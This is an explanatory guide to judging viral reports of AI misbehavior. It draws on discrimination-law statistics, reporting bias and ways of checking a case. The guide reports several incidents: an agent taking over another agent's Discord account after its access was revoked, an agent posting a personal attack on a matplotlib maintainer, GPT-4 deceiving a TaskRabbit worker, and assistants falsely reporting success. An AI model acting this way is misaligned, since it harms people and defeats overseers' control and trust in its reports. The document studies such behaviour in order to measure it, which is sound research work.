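# How to turn viral reports of AI misbehavior into findings that hold up

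## What a viral report shows and what it leaves unknown

A viral report of AI misbehavior is a user's public account, usually with a screenshot or transcript, that spreads widely. It might show a coding agent deleting a database or a chatbot encouraging a user in distress. Such a report can be true without showing how often the behavior happens, whether other systems do the same, or what causes it. Developers, auditors and regulators need those answers before they act. Much of the method for getting them already exists, because US courts and agencies have spent decades weighing individual complaints of discrimination in hiring and lending against statistics on the employer or lender as a whole.

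In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant tells users that it has sent an email when it hasn't. Fifty users post screenshots of this in one week, and the company confirms from its logs that all fifty are authentic and come from different conversations. The product handles a billion conversations a week.

The fifty screenshots show that the behavior happens in ordinary use, and roughly what it looks like. They also show that at least one conversation in 20 million went wrong in this way, but not how many more did. If one affected user in a thousand posts a screenshot, there were 50,000 cases that week, or one conversation in 20,000. If one in 100,000 posts, there were five million cases, or one conversation in 200. The screenshots also don't show whether a rival's assistant or last month's version does better, or whether the problem comes from the model, its connection to the mail server, or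 something about these users' requests.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, points out that when an application has millions of users, even a small probability of failure can affect thousands of people. A failure in one conversation per million would give this product a thousand cases a week, more than enough to produce fifty screenshots. So the posts don't prove that the behavior is common, but even a tiny failure rate could harm many people.

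### Four kinds of claim

People who argue over a viral report are often defending different claims.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | The behavior has happened at least once in real use | The assistant has reported sending an email that it did not send |
| Rate claim | The behavior happens in a stated share of uses, users or decisions | It does this in one of every 2,000 email requests |
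| Comparative claim | The behavior is more frequent in one system, group or period than in another | It does this more often since the March update |
| Causal claim | A named feature of the system produces the behavior or the difference | The update cut the time allowed for sending, and the cut produces the false reports |

One authentic case is enough to show that a behavior occurs, which is useful when people doubt that it does. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched posts on X for screenshots and shared transcripts of "scheming", meaning an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its users or developers did not intend, and of related behavior. From about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026, it identified 698 separate incidents. In one, an operator had revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's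 account to keep posting. Until then, much of the evidence for such behavior had come from experiments that critics considered contrived, and the paper calls its cases "real-world proofs of existence". It concedes that some of the posts may be fake or exaggerated, and that a transcript of an agent deleting files may record plain incompetence. Such a transcript, if authentic, shows that the agent deleted the files, but calling the deletion "scheming" requires further evidence.

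The other claims need evidence that authentic cases alone can't provide, however many there are. To support a claim about a rate, an investigator needs a count of all the cases, posted or not, and a denominator, which is the number of occasions on which the behavior could have occurred. If a bank refused 300 loans, its refusal rate is 75% if 400 people applied but less than 1% if 40,000 did. The investigator also has to choose which occasions to count. Most of the billion conversations in the invented example have nothing to do with email. If ten million do, the 50,000 false reports occurred in one in 200 of the relevant conversations, a hundred times the rate across all conversations.

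A comparative claim needs a comparator, which is the person, group, system or version that the investigator compares with the reported case. It also needs a rate for each, measured in the same way. If an employer turned down a woman for a job, a natural comparator is a man with similar qualifications who applied for the same job. For the email assistant, the comparator could be the previous version, given the same kinds of request.

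Causal claims need all of that and a way to handle confounders. A confounder is a factor linked to both the thing compared and the outcome, and it can create or hide a difference. Suppose a bank refuses more applicants from one town than from its neighbor. If incomes are lower in the first town, that may explain the gap even if the bank ignores addresses.

How a case became public can be a confounder. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cataloged 487 public disclosures about AI agents, systems that act through tools and delegated authority. Among the records where a generative system had acted, real harm followed in 54% of those on fully autonomous systems and 8% of those on copilots that wait for a person's approval. Kumar and colleagues decline to conclude that autonomy makes harm about seven times as likely, because the records reached the public by different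 routes. Nearly all the copilot records came from researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures, which almost never involve real harm. Only two copilot records came from attacks or failures in the field, compared with 33 of the records on fully autonomous systems.

### Why public reports are a selected sample

Viral reports are not a random sample of AI misbehavior. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel between an event and its place in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, keep a record and get that record to a person who will report it, and then the database has to pick the report up. If half the cases that reached each of those five steps passed it, about 3% would end up in the database. Some kinds of cases are also more likely to be lost than others,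 so the cases in the database differ in kind from those that occurred.

The unevenness comes partly from who posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect users of X to lean toward technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, which would over-represent coding agents and under-represent chatbots in health care or education. Many professionals work under confidentiality rules and cannot share a transcript. Less technical users may see the same behavior and not realize it is worth reporting. A coding tool could therefore collect more complaints than a medical chatbot even if it fails less often.

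Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database, a public catalog that depends on journalism, over-represents events that grab attention or touch on a current debate. Slow harm is the most under-represented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. Mengesha and colleagues contrast two examples. In one, an American chatbot produces a shocking output, which goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. In the other, a credit-scoring model penalizes residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No claimant has the money to pursue a case, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

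Some misbehavior is never reported. If an AI falsely says it sent an email and the user believes it, the user has nothing to post. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for false reports of success in session logs, without waiting for a complaint. But investigators with access to logs can still miss these cases if they rely on users to object. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the records of 20,574 coding sessions and counted a case only when the developer visibly pushed back. Their count therefore left out faults that the developer missed or quietly fixed by hand.

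It is fairly clear that the true number of cases is at least the number of reports left after investigators remove fakes and duplicates, and it is probably far higher. But comparisons between products based on report counts can be wrong in either direction.

### What a count of reports mixes together

Mengesha and colleagues separate three quantities that a raw count runs together: how much people use the system, how often a use goes wrong, and how readily people notice and report it. As a formula,

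reports = uses × rate of the behavior × share of cases reported.

In the invented case, the left side is 50 and the number of uses is a billion, so the product of the last two terms is 5 in 100 million, but the value of each term is still unknown. If 100 screenshots appear the following week, the assistant may have become worse, more people may be using it, or users may have started checking their sent mail after seeing the first 50 posts.

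Publicity alone can greatly increase the number of reports about a product. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a single generic brand of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracked the side-effect reports that followed. The national monitoring center received an average of six a month before any press coverage and 79 a month during four months in which television news interviewed unhappy patients, a thirteenfold rise for the same drug. The paper attributes the rise to a nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects come to feel them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. If that explanation is right, both what patients experienced and their readiness to report it changed, so the case does not show how much of the rise came from reporting alone.

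The number of harmful conversations can also rise while the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. These harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, and matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve. But the total number of conversations in which users sought this support tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with harmful responses fell from about 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures to every other chatbot, and the researchers' own uncertainty model assigns only a 59% probability to use having grown while harm per use fell. Someone who saw only the sixfold increase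 in database entries could not tell that the rate may have fallen.

Willingness to report incidents may not keep rising, either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes ways to insure AI agents, suggests that public attention pushes incident counts up, but that individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The number of reported incidents could then stay flat even as the problem grows.

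Drug regulators have long faced this problem. The FDA, the US drug regulator, tells users of its side-effect database that a report does not establish that the product caused the event, and that they cannot estimate from the reports how often an event occurs. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* also quotes a notice on the FDA's dashboard against using the data alone to compare rates between products or over time.

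### Discrimination law as a model

A rejected job applicant is in much the same position as the user with a screenshot. She knows about one decision but cannot see the reasons for it or how the employer treated everyone else, and the employer holds the records that would show both. Discrimination law starts from complaints like hers, and courts have had to settle what one person's account can prove and when statistics are also needed. A viral report can also be a discrimination complaint, as in 2019, when viral posts accused the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits than their husbands.

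Discrimination law distinguishes several wrongs. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a manager turns down a qualified applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule falls harder on a protected group without adequate justification. For example, an employer might set a minimum height for office clerks that excludes far more women than men. A pattern or practice is discrimination as an organization's regular way of operating, as when a lender's branches routinely charge Black borrowers more than white borrowers with the same credit record. A single decision can amount to disparate treatment, but disparate impact and pattern-or-practice claims concern many decisions, so statistics help in assessing them.

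The basic tool is the standard deviation test, which counts how many standard deviations separate the observed number from the number expected by chance. For n independent decisions with an expected share p, the expected count is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). If a fair coin is tossed 100 times, the expected number of heads is 100 × 0.5 = 50, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Sixty heads is two standard deviations above the expected count, and a result at least that far from 50, in either direction, occurs about six times in a hundred. Sixty-five heads is three standard deviations above, and a result at least that far from 50 occurs fewer than four times in a thousand. The same test applies when an employer hires 100 people from a large pool of qualified applicants, half of them women. If 35 of the hires are women, the shortfall is also three standard deviations,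 and chance is a poor explanation. The test cannot identify a better one. Confounders could still account for the shortfall, and the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges, has separate headings for confounding variables and for rival hypotheses.

Nobody can run this test with only the fifty screenshots, because both n and p are missing. Company logs could supply n. The law is less helpful for finding p, since much AI misbehavior involves no protected group. Software that screens job applicants or sets credit limits fits the legal model closely, because the share of women among qualified applicants gives an expected number. The email assistant fails men and women alike, and no applicant pool determines how many false reports to expect from it. An investigator has to pick a standard, perhaps the previous version or a competing product, and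 defend the choice. The assumption of independence is also weaker. One faulty update can produce thousands of identical failures in an afternoon, and an analyst who treats them as separate decisions will overstate the strength of the evidence.

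## How courts weigh individual stories against statistics

US courts use one structure of proof when an applicant says an employer rejected her because of her race, and another when a government agency says the employer discriminates routinely, across thousands of decisions. Courts developed both under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

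### Proving one case

The structure for an individual claim comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The aircraft maker laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, in 1964. He then joined protests against the company's treatment of Black workers, including a "stall-in" in which protesters' cars blocked roads to the plant. When the company advertised for mechanics in 1965, Green applied, but it rejected him, citing the protests.

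Employers rarely announce that they rejected someone because of race, so the Court set out a way to infer the motive by elimination:

1. The plaintiff presents a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. In a hiring case, she shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she applied for an open job and had the qualifications, that the employer rejected her, and that it went on looking for people with similar qualifications.
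2. The employer gives a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection.
3. The plaintiff tries to show that this reason is a pretext, or cover, for discrimination.

The first step rules out the two most common innocent explanations, that the applicant was unqualified or that there was no vacancy. The employer then has to give its reasons. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Court held that the employer only has to explain those reasons clearly and doesn't have to persuade the judge that they were the real ones. The plaintiff still has to prove discrimination.

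Courts do most of this weighing at the pretext step. The Court suggested that Green look for white workers whom the company had kept or rehired after equally serious acts against it. He could also use statistics on how the company treated Black workers in general. But the Court warned that statistics might not be enough to show why the company had refused to rehire him, especially if it had a good reason. Green eventually lost because the trial court found that the company had in fact refused him because of his protests.

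An investigator can use the same process of elimination on a report about an AI system, looking for a cause instead of a motive. In the email example, the user would show that she had connected her mail account and clearly asked the assistant to send a message, and that the assistant told her it had sent the message when none went out. The company might answer that the mail server was down. That explanation fails if the company's logs contain the same false reports on days when the server was working.

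### Teamsters: large disparities and forty accounts

A pattern-or-practice claim starts with an employer's overall conduct rather than one worker's case. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a national trucking company of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its long-distance driving jobs, which generally paid more than driving in the city or servicing trucks. The government had to prove more than isolated or accidental acts.

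In March 1971 the company had 6,472 employees, of whom 5% were Black and 4% had Spanish surnames. Among its 1,828 line drivers, eight were Black (0.4%) and five had Spanish surnames (0.3%). All eight Black drivers had joined after the litigation began. Between July 1965, when Title VII took effect, and January 1969, the company had hired hundreds of line drivers, none of them Black.

The company objected that comparisons with the local population were unfair because they didn't show who lived near a terminal or could do the work. The Court replied with a comparison among people who already drove for the company. Of 2,919 white drivers, 62% had line jobs, compared with 7% (13) of the 180 Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers. These drivers were willing to work, could get to the terminal and were often qualified to drive a truck in the city.

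The Court didn't calculate standard deviations, but the figures make it possible. About 59% of all the drivers had line jobs, so about 105 of the 180 would have had one at that rate. The standard deviation is √(180 × 0.59 × 0.41), or about 6.6. The actual number was 13, roughly 14 standard deviations below the expected number, and chance isn't a serious explanation for a gap of that size. A month later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Court took up the harder question of what to compare a workforce with when the choice of comparison changes the result.

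The government also called witnesses who described more than 40 specific instances of discrimination. George Taylor, a Black city driver in Los Angeles, asked his terminal manager in 1968 about becoming a line driver. The manager told him that the company wasn't ready and that he should give it time. Feliberto Trujillo, a dock worker in Denver, applied for a line job in 1967. A personnel officer told him that being a Chicano was one strike against him and that the officer knew of no Chicano drivers in the system.

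The Court wrote that the witnesses "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life." A low share of minority line drivers could have meant that few minority workers wanted the job, and the opinion notes that not every driver wanted it. The testimony addressed this possibility by showing that qualified people had asked for the work and that managers had ignored them, misled them about the requirements or held them to different standards.

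The Court did not require such testimony. The company argued that statistics could never establish a pattern by themselves, but the Court disagreed, citing jury-selection cases that had relied on them. It added that a defendant can rebut statistics like any other evidence and that a small sample weakens them. The company's best rebuttal was that there had been little turnover since 1965, so its drivers were still the white drivers of earlier years. The Court said this would have been a strong argument for an employer that had hired almost nobody, but the company's own records showed that it had hired more people than that.

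Proof of a pattern doesn't establish which individuals it harmed. The trial court had found convincing evidence of harm for 30 people, probable harm for four, and no evidence either way for more than 300 others. The Supreme Court held that once the government had proved the pattern, a court should presume that any minority applicant the company rejected while the policy was in force was a victim. The company could then rebut that presumption by showing a lawful reason for a particular rejection. Workers who had never applied first had to prove that they would have done so if not for the discrimination.

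The Court gave two main grounds for that presumption, and they don't apply equally well to AI. First, a proven pattern makes it more likely that any given decision was part of it. This is persuasive when a company has turned away nearly everyone in a group, but much weaker when an assistant falsely reports one email in 200, because a randomly chosen email from the same week is still almost certainly fine. Second, the employer holds the records and is best placed to explain a particular decision. This applies even more strongly to an AI developer. If a user complains of a missing email from the week of a known fault, it makes sense to ask the company to check its logs before asking the user for more proof.

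### Sears: statistics without victims

In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, tried to prove a national pattern of sex discrimination almost entirely with statistics. Sears salespeople who worked on commission, mostly selling expensive goods such as appliances, usually earned more than its other sales staff. Between 1973 and 1980, women made up about 61% of applicants for full-time sales jobs but only about 27% of the people Sears hired for full-time commission sales. The EEOC called no witness who said Sears had refused her a commission job because she was a woman. Sears won at trial, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the result in 1988.

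The majority's main reason was that the EEOC had assumed that men and women who applied for sales work were equally interested in commission jobs and similarly qualified for them. Sears offered testimony from its managers and surveys of its employees to show that women were less interested. The managers said that many women disliked the risk and competition of commission work, or preferred to sell other products. The trial judge believed this evidence, and the majority found no clear error.

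The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose 610 women and 390 men apply for sales jobs. If all of them want commission work and are equally qualified, women should get about 61% of the commission jobs. If every man wants it but only one woman in four does, women make up 28% of the interested applicants, and Sears's hiring looks almost exactly proportional. But a fourfold difference in interest is a large assumption. The EEOC had also adjusted some of its analyses for applicants' experience and education, and disparities remained. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had held in *Bazemore v. Friday* that a statistical analysis can be good evidence even if it leaves out some relevant factors.

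The majority accepted that a plaintiff can win with statistics alone. But it let the trial judge count the missing witnesses against the EEOC, because the statistics rested on disputed assumptions and testimony from women might have supported them.

Judge Richard Cudahy, dissenting in part, objected that the majority had accepted women's supposed lack of interest as a complete explanation for very large disparities. He thought the reasoning resembled old stereotypes about what kind of work makes women happy. His objection applies beyond sex discrimination, because a defendant can explain away almost any gap by attributing enough of it to the preferences of the people affected. An investigator should therefore ask for evidence of how large the difference in preferences is, not just evidence that it exists.

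The lack of witnesses should count for less if victims could not have recognized what happened to them. A woman who applied for a sales job and ended up selling cosmetics might never learn that Sears had sent men with similar applications to the appliance department. But the EEOC described a practice across a national chain over eight years, and some women would probably have asked for commission work and heard a revealing answer, as Taylor and Trujillo did.

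AI investigators with access to logs have less excuse for reporting a statistic without checking individual cases. They don't need to wait for victims to come forward, because they can read a random sample of the conversations behind the statistic, as far as privacy rules allow. If an automated count finds 50,000 false reports of sent emails, and a hundred randomly chosen cases turn out to be mostly users' jokes about sending emails, the count is wrong. If the hundred cases show the AI confirming that an email was sent after the connection failed, the investigator has also learned something about the cause.

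### Wal-Mart: 120 accounts and 1.5 million women

In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011, three women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former female employees. They argued that Wal-Mart let local managers decide pay and promotion with few rules, and that these managers favored men. As evidence, they offered statistical analyses, a sociologist's testimony about the company's culture, and accounts from about 120 women.

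The question before the Court was class certification, which is the decision whether one lawsuit can resolve many people's claims together. Among other things, the claims must share a question whose answer helps to resolve all of them at once. Five justices held that these claims did not. The Court never decided whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. (All nine justices agreed on a separate point, that the women had sought back pay under the wrong part of the class action rules.)

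Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, compared the accounts with those in *Teamsters*, where the government had produced about 40 accounts for a group of roughly 334 people, or one for every eight. The Wal-Mart plaintiffs had one for every 12,500 people, and their accounts came from about 235 of the company's 3,400 stores. More than half were from six states, and 14 states had none. Scalia wrote that even if all the accounts were true, they would not show that the whole company operated under a general policy of discrimination.

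He denied setting a quota for anecdotes and said plaintiffs could offer as few as they liked. But he said that when the claim is about a general policy, a few anecdotes picked from millions of decisions "prove nothing at all." That goes too far if it means the accounts have no value, since each could still show what one manager did. As evidence about 3,400 stores, though, the 120 accounts had the same weakness as screenshots on social media. They came from women who had come forward or whom lawyers had found, and nobody could say how well they represented the rest.

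The majority also found the statistics too coarse. The plaintiffs' main expert had reported differences in pay and promotion in each of Wal-Mart's regions, but a regional difference could come from a small number of stores. In a company with 100 stores of equal size, for example, the average pay gap is 1% whether every store pays women 1% less than men or ten stores pay women 10% less and the other 90 pay men and women the same. In the majority's view, even a gap in every store would not have been enough, because managers using their own discretion might have produced it for different reasons.

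Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed, joined by three colleagues. Women held 70% of Wal-Mart's hourly jobs but only 33% of its management jobs. She thought that leaving pay and promotion to the largely unguided judgment of managers, most of them men with a shared corporate culture, could be the common practice. Its effect on women would then be a question for the whole class. She also disputed the majority's description of the statistics, saying that the expert's analysis had accounted for the store where each employee worked and had found disparities within stores. She argued that *Teamsters* could hardly require a minimum number of anecdotes, because under that decision statistics alone could suffice.

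The two sides differed partly over what counts as a practice. If the practice is a biased rule that every manager follows, the evidence has to show that managers across the stores followed it. If the practice is the decision to give managers so much freedom, a company-wide result is more informative. An AI developer faces a similar choice. One model may answer every user, which makes a common cause more likely than it was among thousands of Wal-Mart managers. But a product may use several models, or give the same model different instructions for different customers. The failures in fifty screenshots from one business customer's users could be caused by that customer's settings, and a failure rate averaged over the whole product would hide this.

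### Mobley v. Workday: from one applicant to a collective action

The best-known current case on AI hiring began with one person's experience. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression (Fisher Phillips, 2025, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*). He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of staff-management systems. He alleges that the screening software blocked him before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). He sued in federal court in California in 2023. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

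His complaint described a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. The timing is useful evidence that the rejection was automated, since a recruiter is unlikely to have read the application in the middle of the night, but it does not show that the software considered his race, age or health.

A hundred rejections in a row are hard to interpret without knowing how often other applicants are rejected. If an ordinary applicant passes the initial screening 5% of the time and each result is independent, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.95^100, or about six in a thousand. If 100,000 people each sent 100 applications, about 590 of them would have Mobley's record without any discrimination. A résumé flaw that every employer disliked would make such a run even more likely.

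In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin nevertheless let the case continue. On a motion to dismiss, which Bussing (2026) calls the defendant's legal "So what?" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the judge assumes that the complaint is true and asks only whether the law would then provide a remedy. Lin found a disparate impact claim plausible, given Mobley's complete lack of success and his allegations about bias in the tools and their training data. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

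She also had to decide whether the law covered a software supplier that does not hire the applicants. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she accepted the theory that Workday could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The EEOC had supported Mobley with a friend-of-the-court brief. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency had never brought a suit of its own over an employer's use of AI.

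The plaintiffs need more than Mobley's history to win on disparate impact. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a law review article on the case, sets out the steps. The plaintiff must first identify a specific neutral practice and show that it has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would meet the employer's needs without the same effect. The first step requires the screening results of many other applicants, which the companies hold.

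On May 16, 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action under the federal law against age discrimination. As Fisher Phillips explains, this allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's system had allegedly not recommended. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Lin thought they still shared the same central issue, which was whether the recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants. The system was the kind of shared mechanism that the *Wal-Mart* majority had failed to find among thousands of managers. However, the standard for preliminary approval was easier to meet than the one in *Wal-Mart*.

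The rulings of 2026 have mostly concerned which laws apply. On June 22, Lin dismissed some claims but kept others under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the screening tools from California, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). Workday also sought an immediate appeal of a decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Lin refused because an appeal at that point would not advance the litigation, according to a July 6 report on Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. By then, the case had run for more than three years without a finding on whether the tools discriminate.

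### Disparate impact after the 2025 executive order

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate impact liability, the theory Mobley's case depends on. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review their pending cases and existing rules.

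The agencies acted over the following months:

- The EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Workers could still take their claims to court themselves.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lending to consumers, began in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination.
- The Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. Private citizens can't fill that gap, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that only the government could enforce such rules.
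- The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate impact rules for housing and leave the matter to the courts.

An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognized it in age discrimination law in 2005 and in housing law in 2015. Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue under those laws, though they have to pay for the lawyers and statisticians that an agency would otherwise provide.

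Several states have moved in the opposite direction. California's rules on automated decision systems in employment, in effect since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that December. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations including that its automated lending model unfairly affected Black and Hispanic applicants. The executive order asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such state rules, so they may face challenges too.

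These changes affect who can bring a claim and whether an employer has to justify a gap it did not intend, but not whether the gap exists or how to measure it. *Teamsters* was a disparate treatment case, in which the government used statistics to prove that the company discriminated on purpose. The same calculations would remain useful evidence even if Congress abolished disparate impact. The legal theory doesn't matter for most AI misbehavior, such as an assistant claiming to have sent emails it never sent, because people can object to it without relying on discrimination law.

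### Putting stories and statistics together

An investigator needs statistics to show how large a problem is and individual stories to show how it happens, so one who starts with either should look for the other.

Anyone starting with viral reports should first check where they come from, as the *Wal-Mart* majority did when it looked at which stores and states the employees' accounts came from. If all fifty email reports involve one version of the assistant or one mail provider, that pattern may point to the cause, but it is a poor basis for a claim about the whole product. The next step is to count failures among all email requests, including those from people who never complained.

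An investigator who starts with a suspicious number should read some of the cases behind it, because they can rule out innocent explanations, as the testimony did in *Teamsters*. The investigator should pick some of those cases at random, since the most vivid ones may have unusual causes.

If complaints rise sharply while the measured failure rate stays flat, publicity may have made users more willing to report, or the measurement may be missing a new kind of failure. Reading the new complaints and checking whether the automated count included them can show which explanation is right. If the measured rate is high but nobody complains, the measurement is doubtful for a failure that users would notice, such as deleted files. Users may not notice an unsent email, so a lack of complaints about unsent emails doesn't cast the same doubt.

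## Checking a report and defining the behavior to count

Before counting how often the email assistant falsely says it sent a message, an investigator has to find out what happened in the cases users posted, and then decide what will count as another case. An error at either step affects every later number.

### Getting the whole record

In the 1970s several research teams believed they were teaching apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and the story became famous. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. When he played back the videos, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim to make the right signs.

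Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tell this story in *Lessons from a Chimp* as a warning to people who study scheming in AI. They argue that much of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. Researchers pick striking examples from a large volume of output, and readers then cite them as firmer evidence than they are. One much-repeated story is that OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell what other hints the model had. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to keep giving examples but also state how often the behavior occurred and in what circumstances.

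The first step in checking a viral report is to get the full conversation or log, starting with the first instruction. A cropped screenshot can hide the message in which the user asked the AI to play a villain. A link to the conversation on the developer's own site is better evidence, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider such links impossible to fake. If the report is about an agent, the investigator also needs the commands it ran and their results. An agent's own description of its actions is not enough, even if it is a confession. Several cases in *Scheming in the wild* include an AI "admitting" to deception after the user accused it, but chatbots often agree with accusations whether or not they are true.

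The investigator should also record the setup:

- the model and its exact version
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions from the developer or a business customer, which the user may never see
- the tools the system could use and the permissions it had
- anything it had stored in memory from earlier conversations

News stories often get such details wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to check 253 records of agent incidents against the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. They could not confirm seven, and the sources contradicted two. In one of the two, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated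 and concluded that the cause was human error. Errors about what happened were rare, but these records had already been screened, and unscreened screenshots are probably less reliable.

### What people told the system to do

In February 2026 an AI agent offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The episode's score of 8 out of 9 is the highest in *Scheming in the wild*.

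Before the agent's operator came forward, the Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, published a skeptical reading of the incident. It asked which model was involved, whether a person had set up the account and the blog, and whether anyone had told the agent to react angrily to rejection. It argued more broadly that evidence of AI autonomy disappears once people can see the instructions behind it.

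The operator then came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reviewed the evidence in an AI Incident Database post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, create a website and blog often about its work. When the agent mentioned someone's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be "an asshole". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

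The skeptics were right that a person's instructions mattered. The operator had asked for the blog, and the personality file encouraged confrontation. But none of the disclosed instructions told the agent to attack anyone, so they don't fully explain the behavior. The disclosure may also be incomplete. The operator has a reason to play down their role, and the only available activity logs cover the agent's actions on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he cited a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them.

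If the operator ordered the post, the agent obeyed a malicious instruction, and the rubric in *Scheming in the wild* would score the case 0 as deliberate misuse. If the operator only wrote the combative personality file, the attack was a foreseeable result of a careless setup. The agent could also edit that file, and if it added the combative lines itself, its behavior had drifted from what any person had chosen.

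Shambaugh replies that the exact scenario makes little difference to the rest of us, because personalized harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. That is a good reason to take the harm seriously, but the remedy still depends on who started the attack, since a developer would deal with malicious customers differently from a model that attacks people unprompted. The evidence supports the modest existence claim that an agent probably published a personal attack nobody had asked for. It doesn't support a claim about a particular model, because the operator switched between several.

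### Rerunning the case

The next check is to run the same request many times with the same setup, because a model can respond differently each time. If the email assistant makes a false report in one of every 200 attempts, there is about a 93% chance that 15 reruns will produce no false reports. An investigator would need about 600 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

After n runs without a failure, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion, is 3.84/(n + 3.84). Wang and colleagues note that the failure rate could still be as high as about 20% after 15 such runs and 11% after 30. These limits apply only to the conditions of the rerun, which may lack whatever triggered the original failure.

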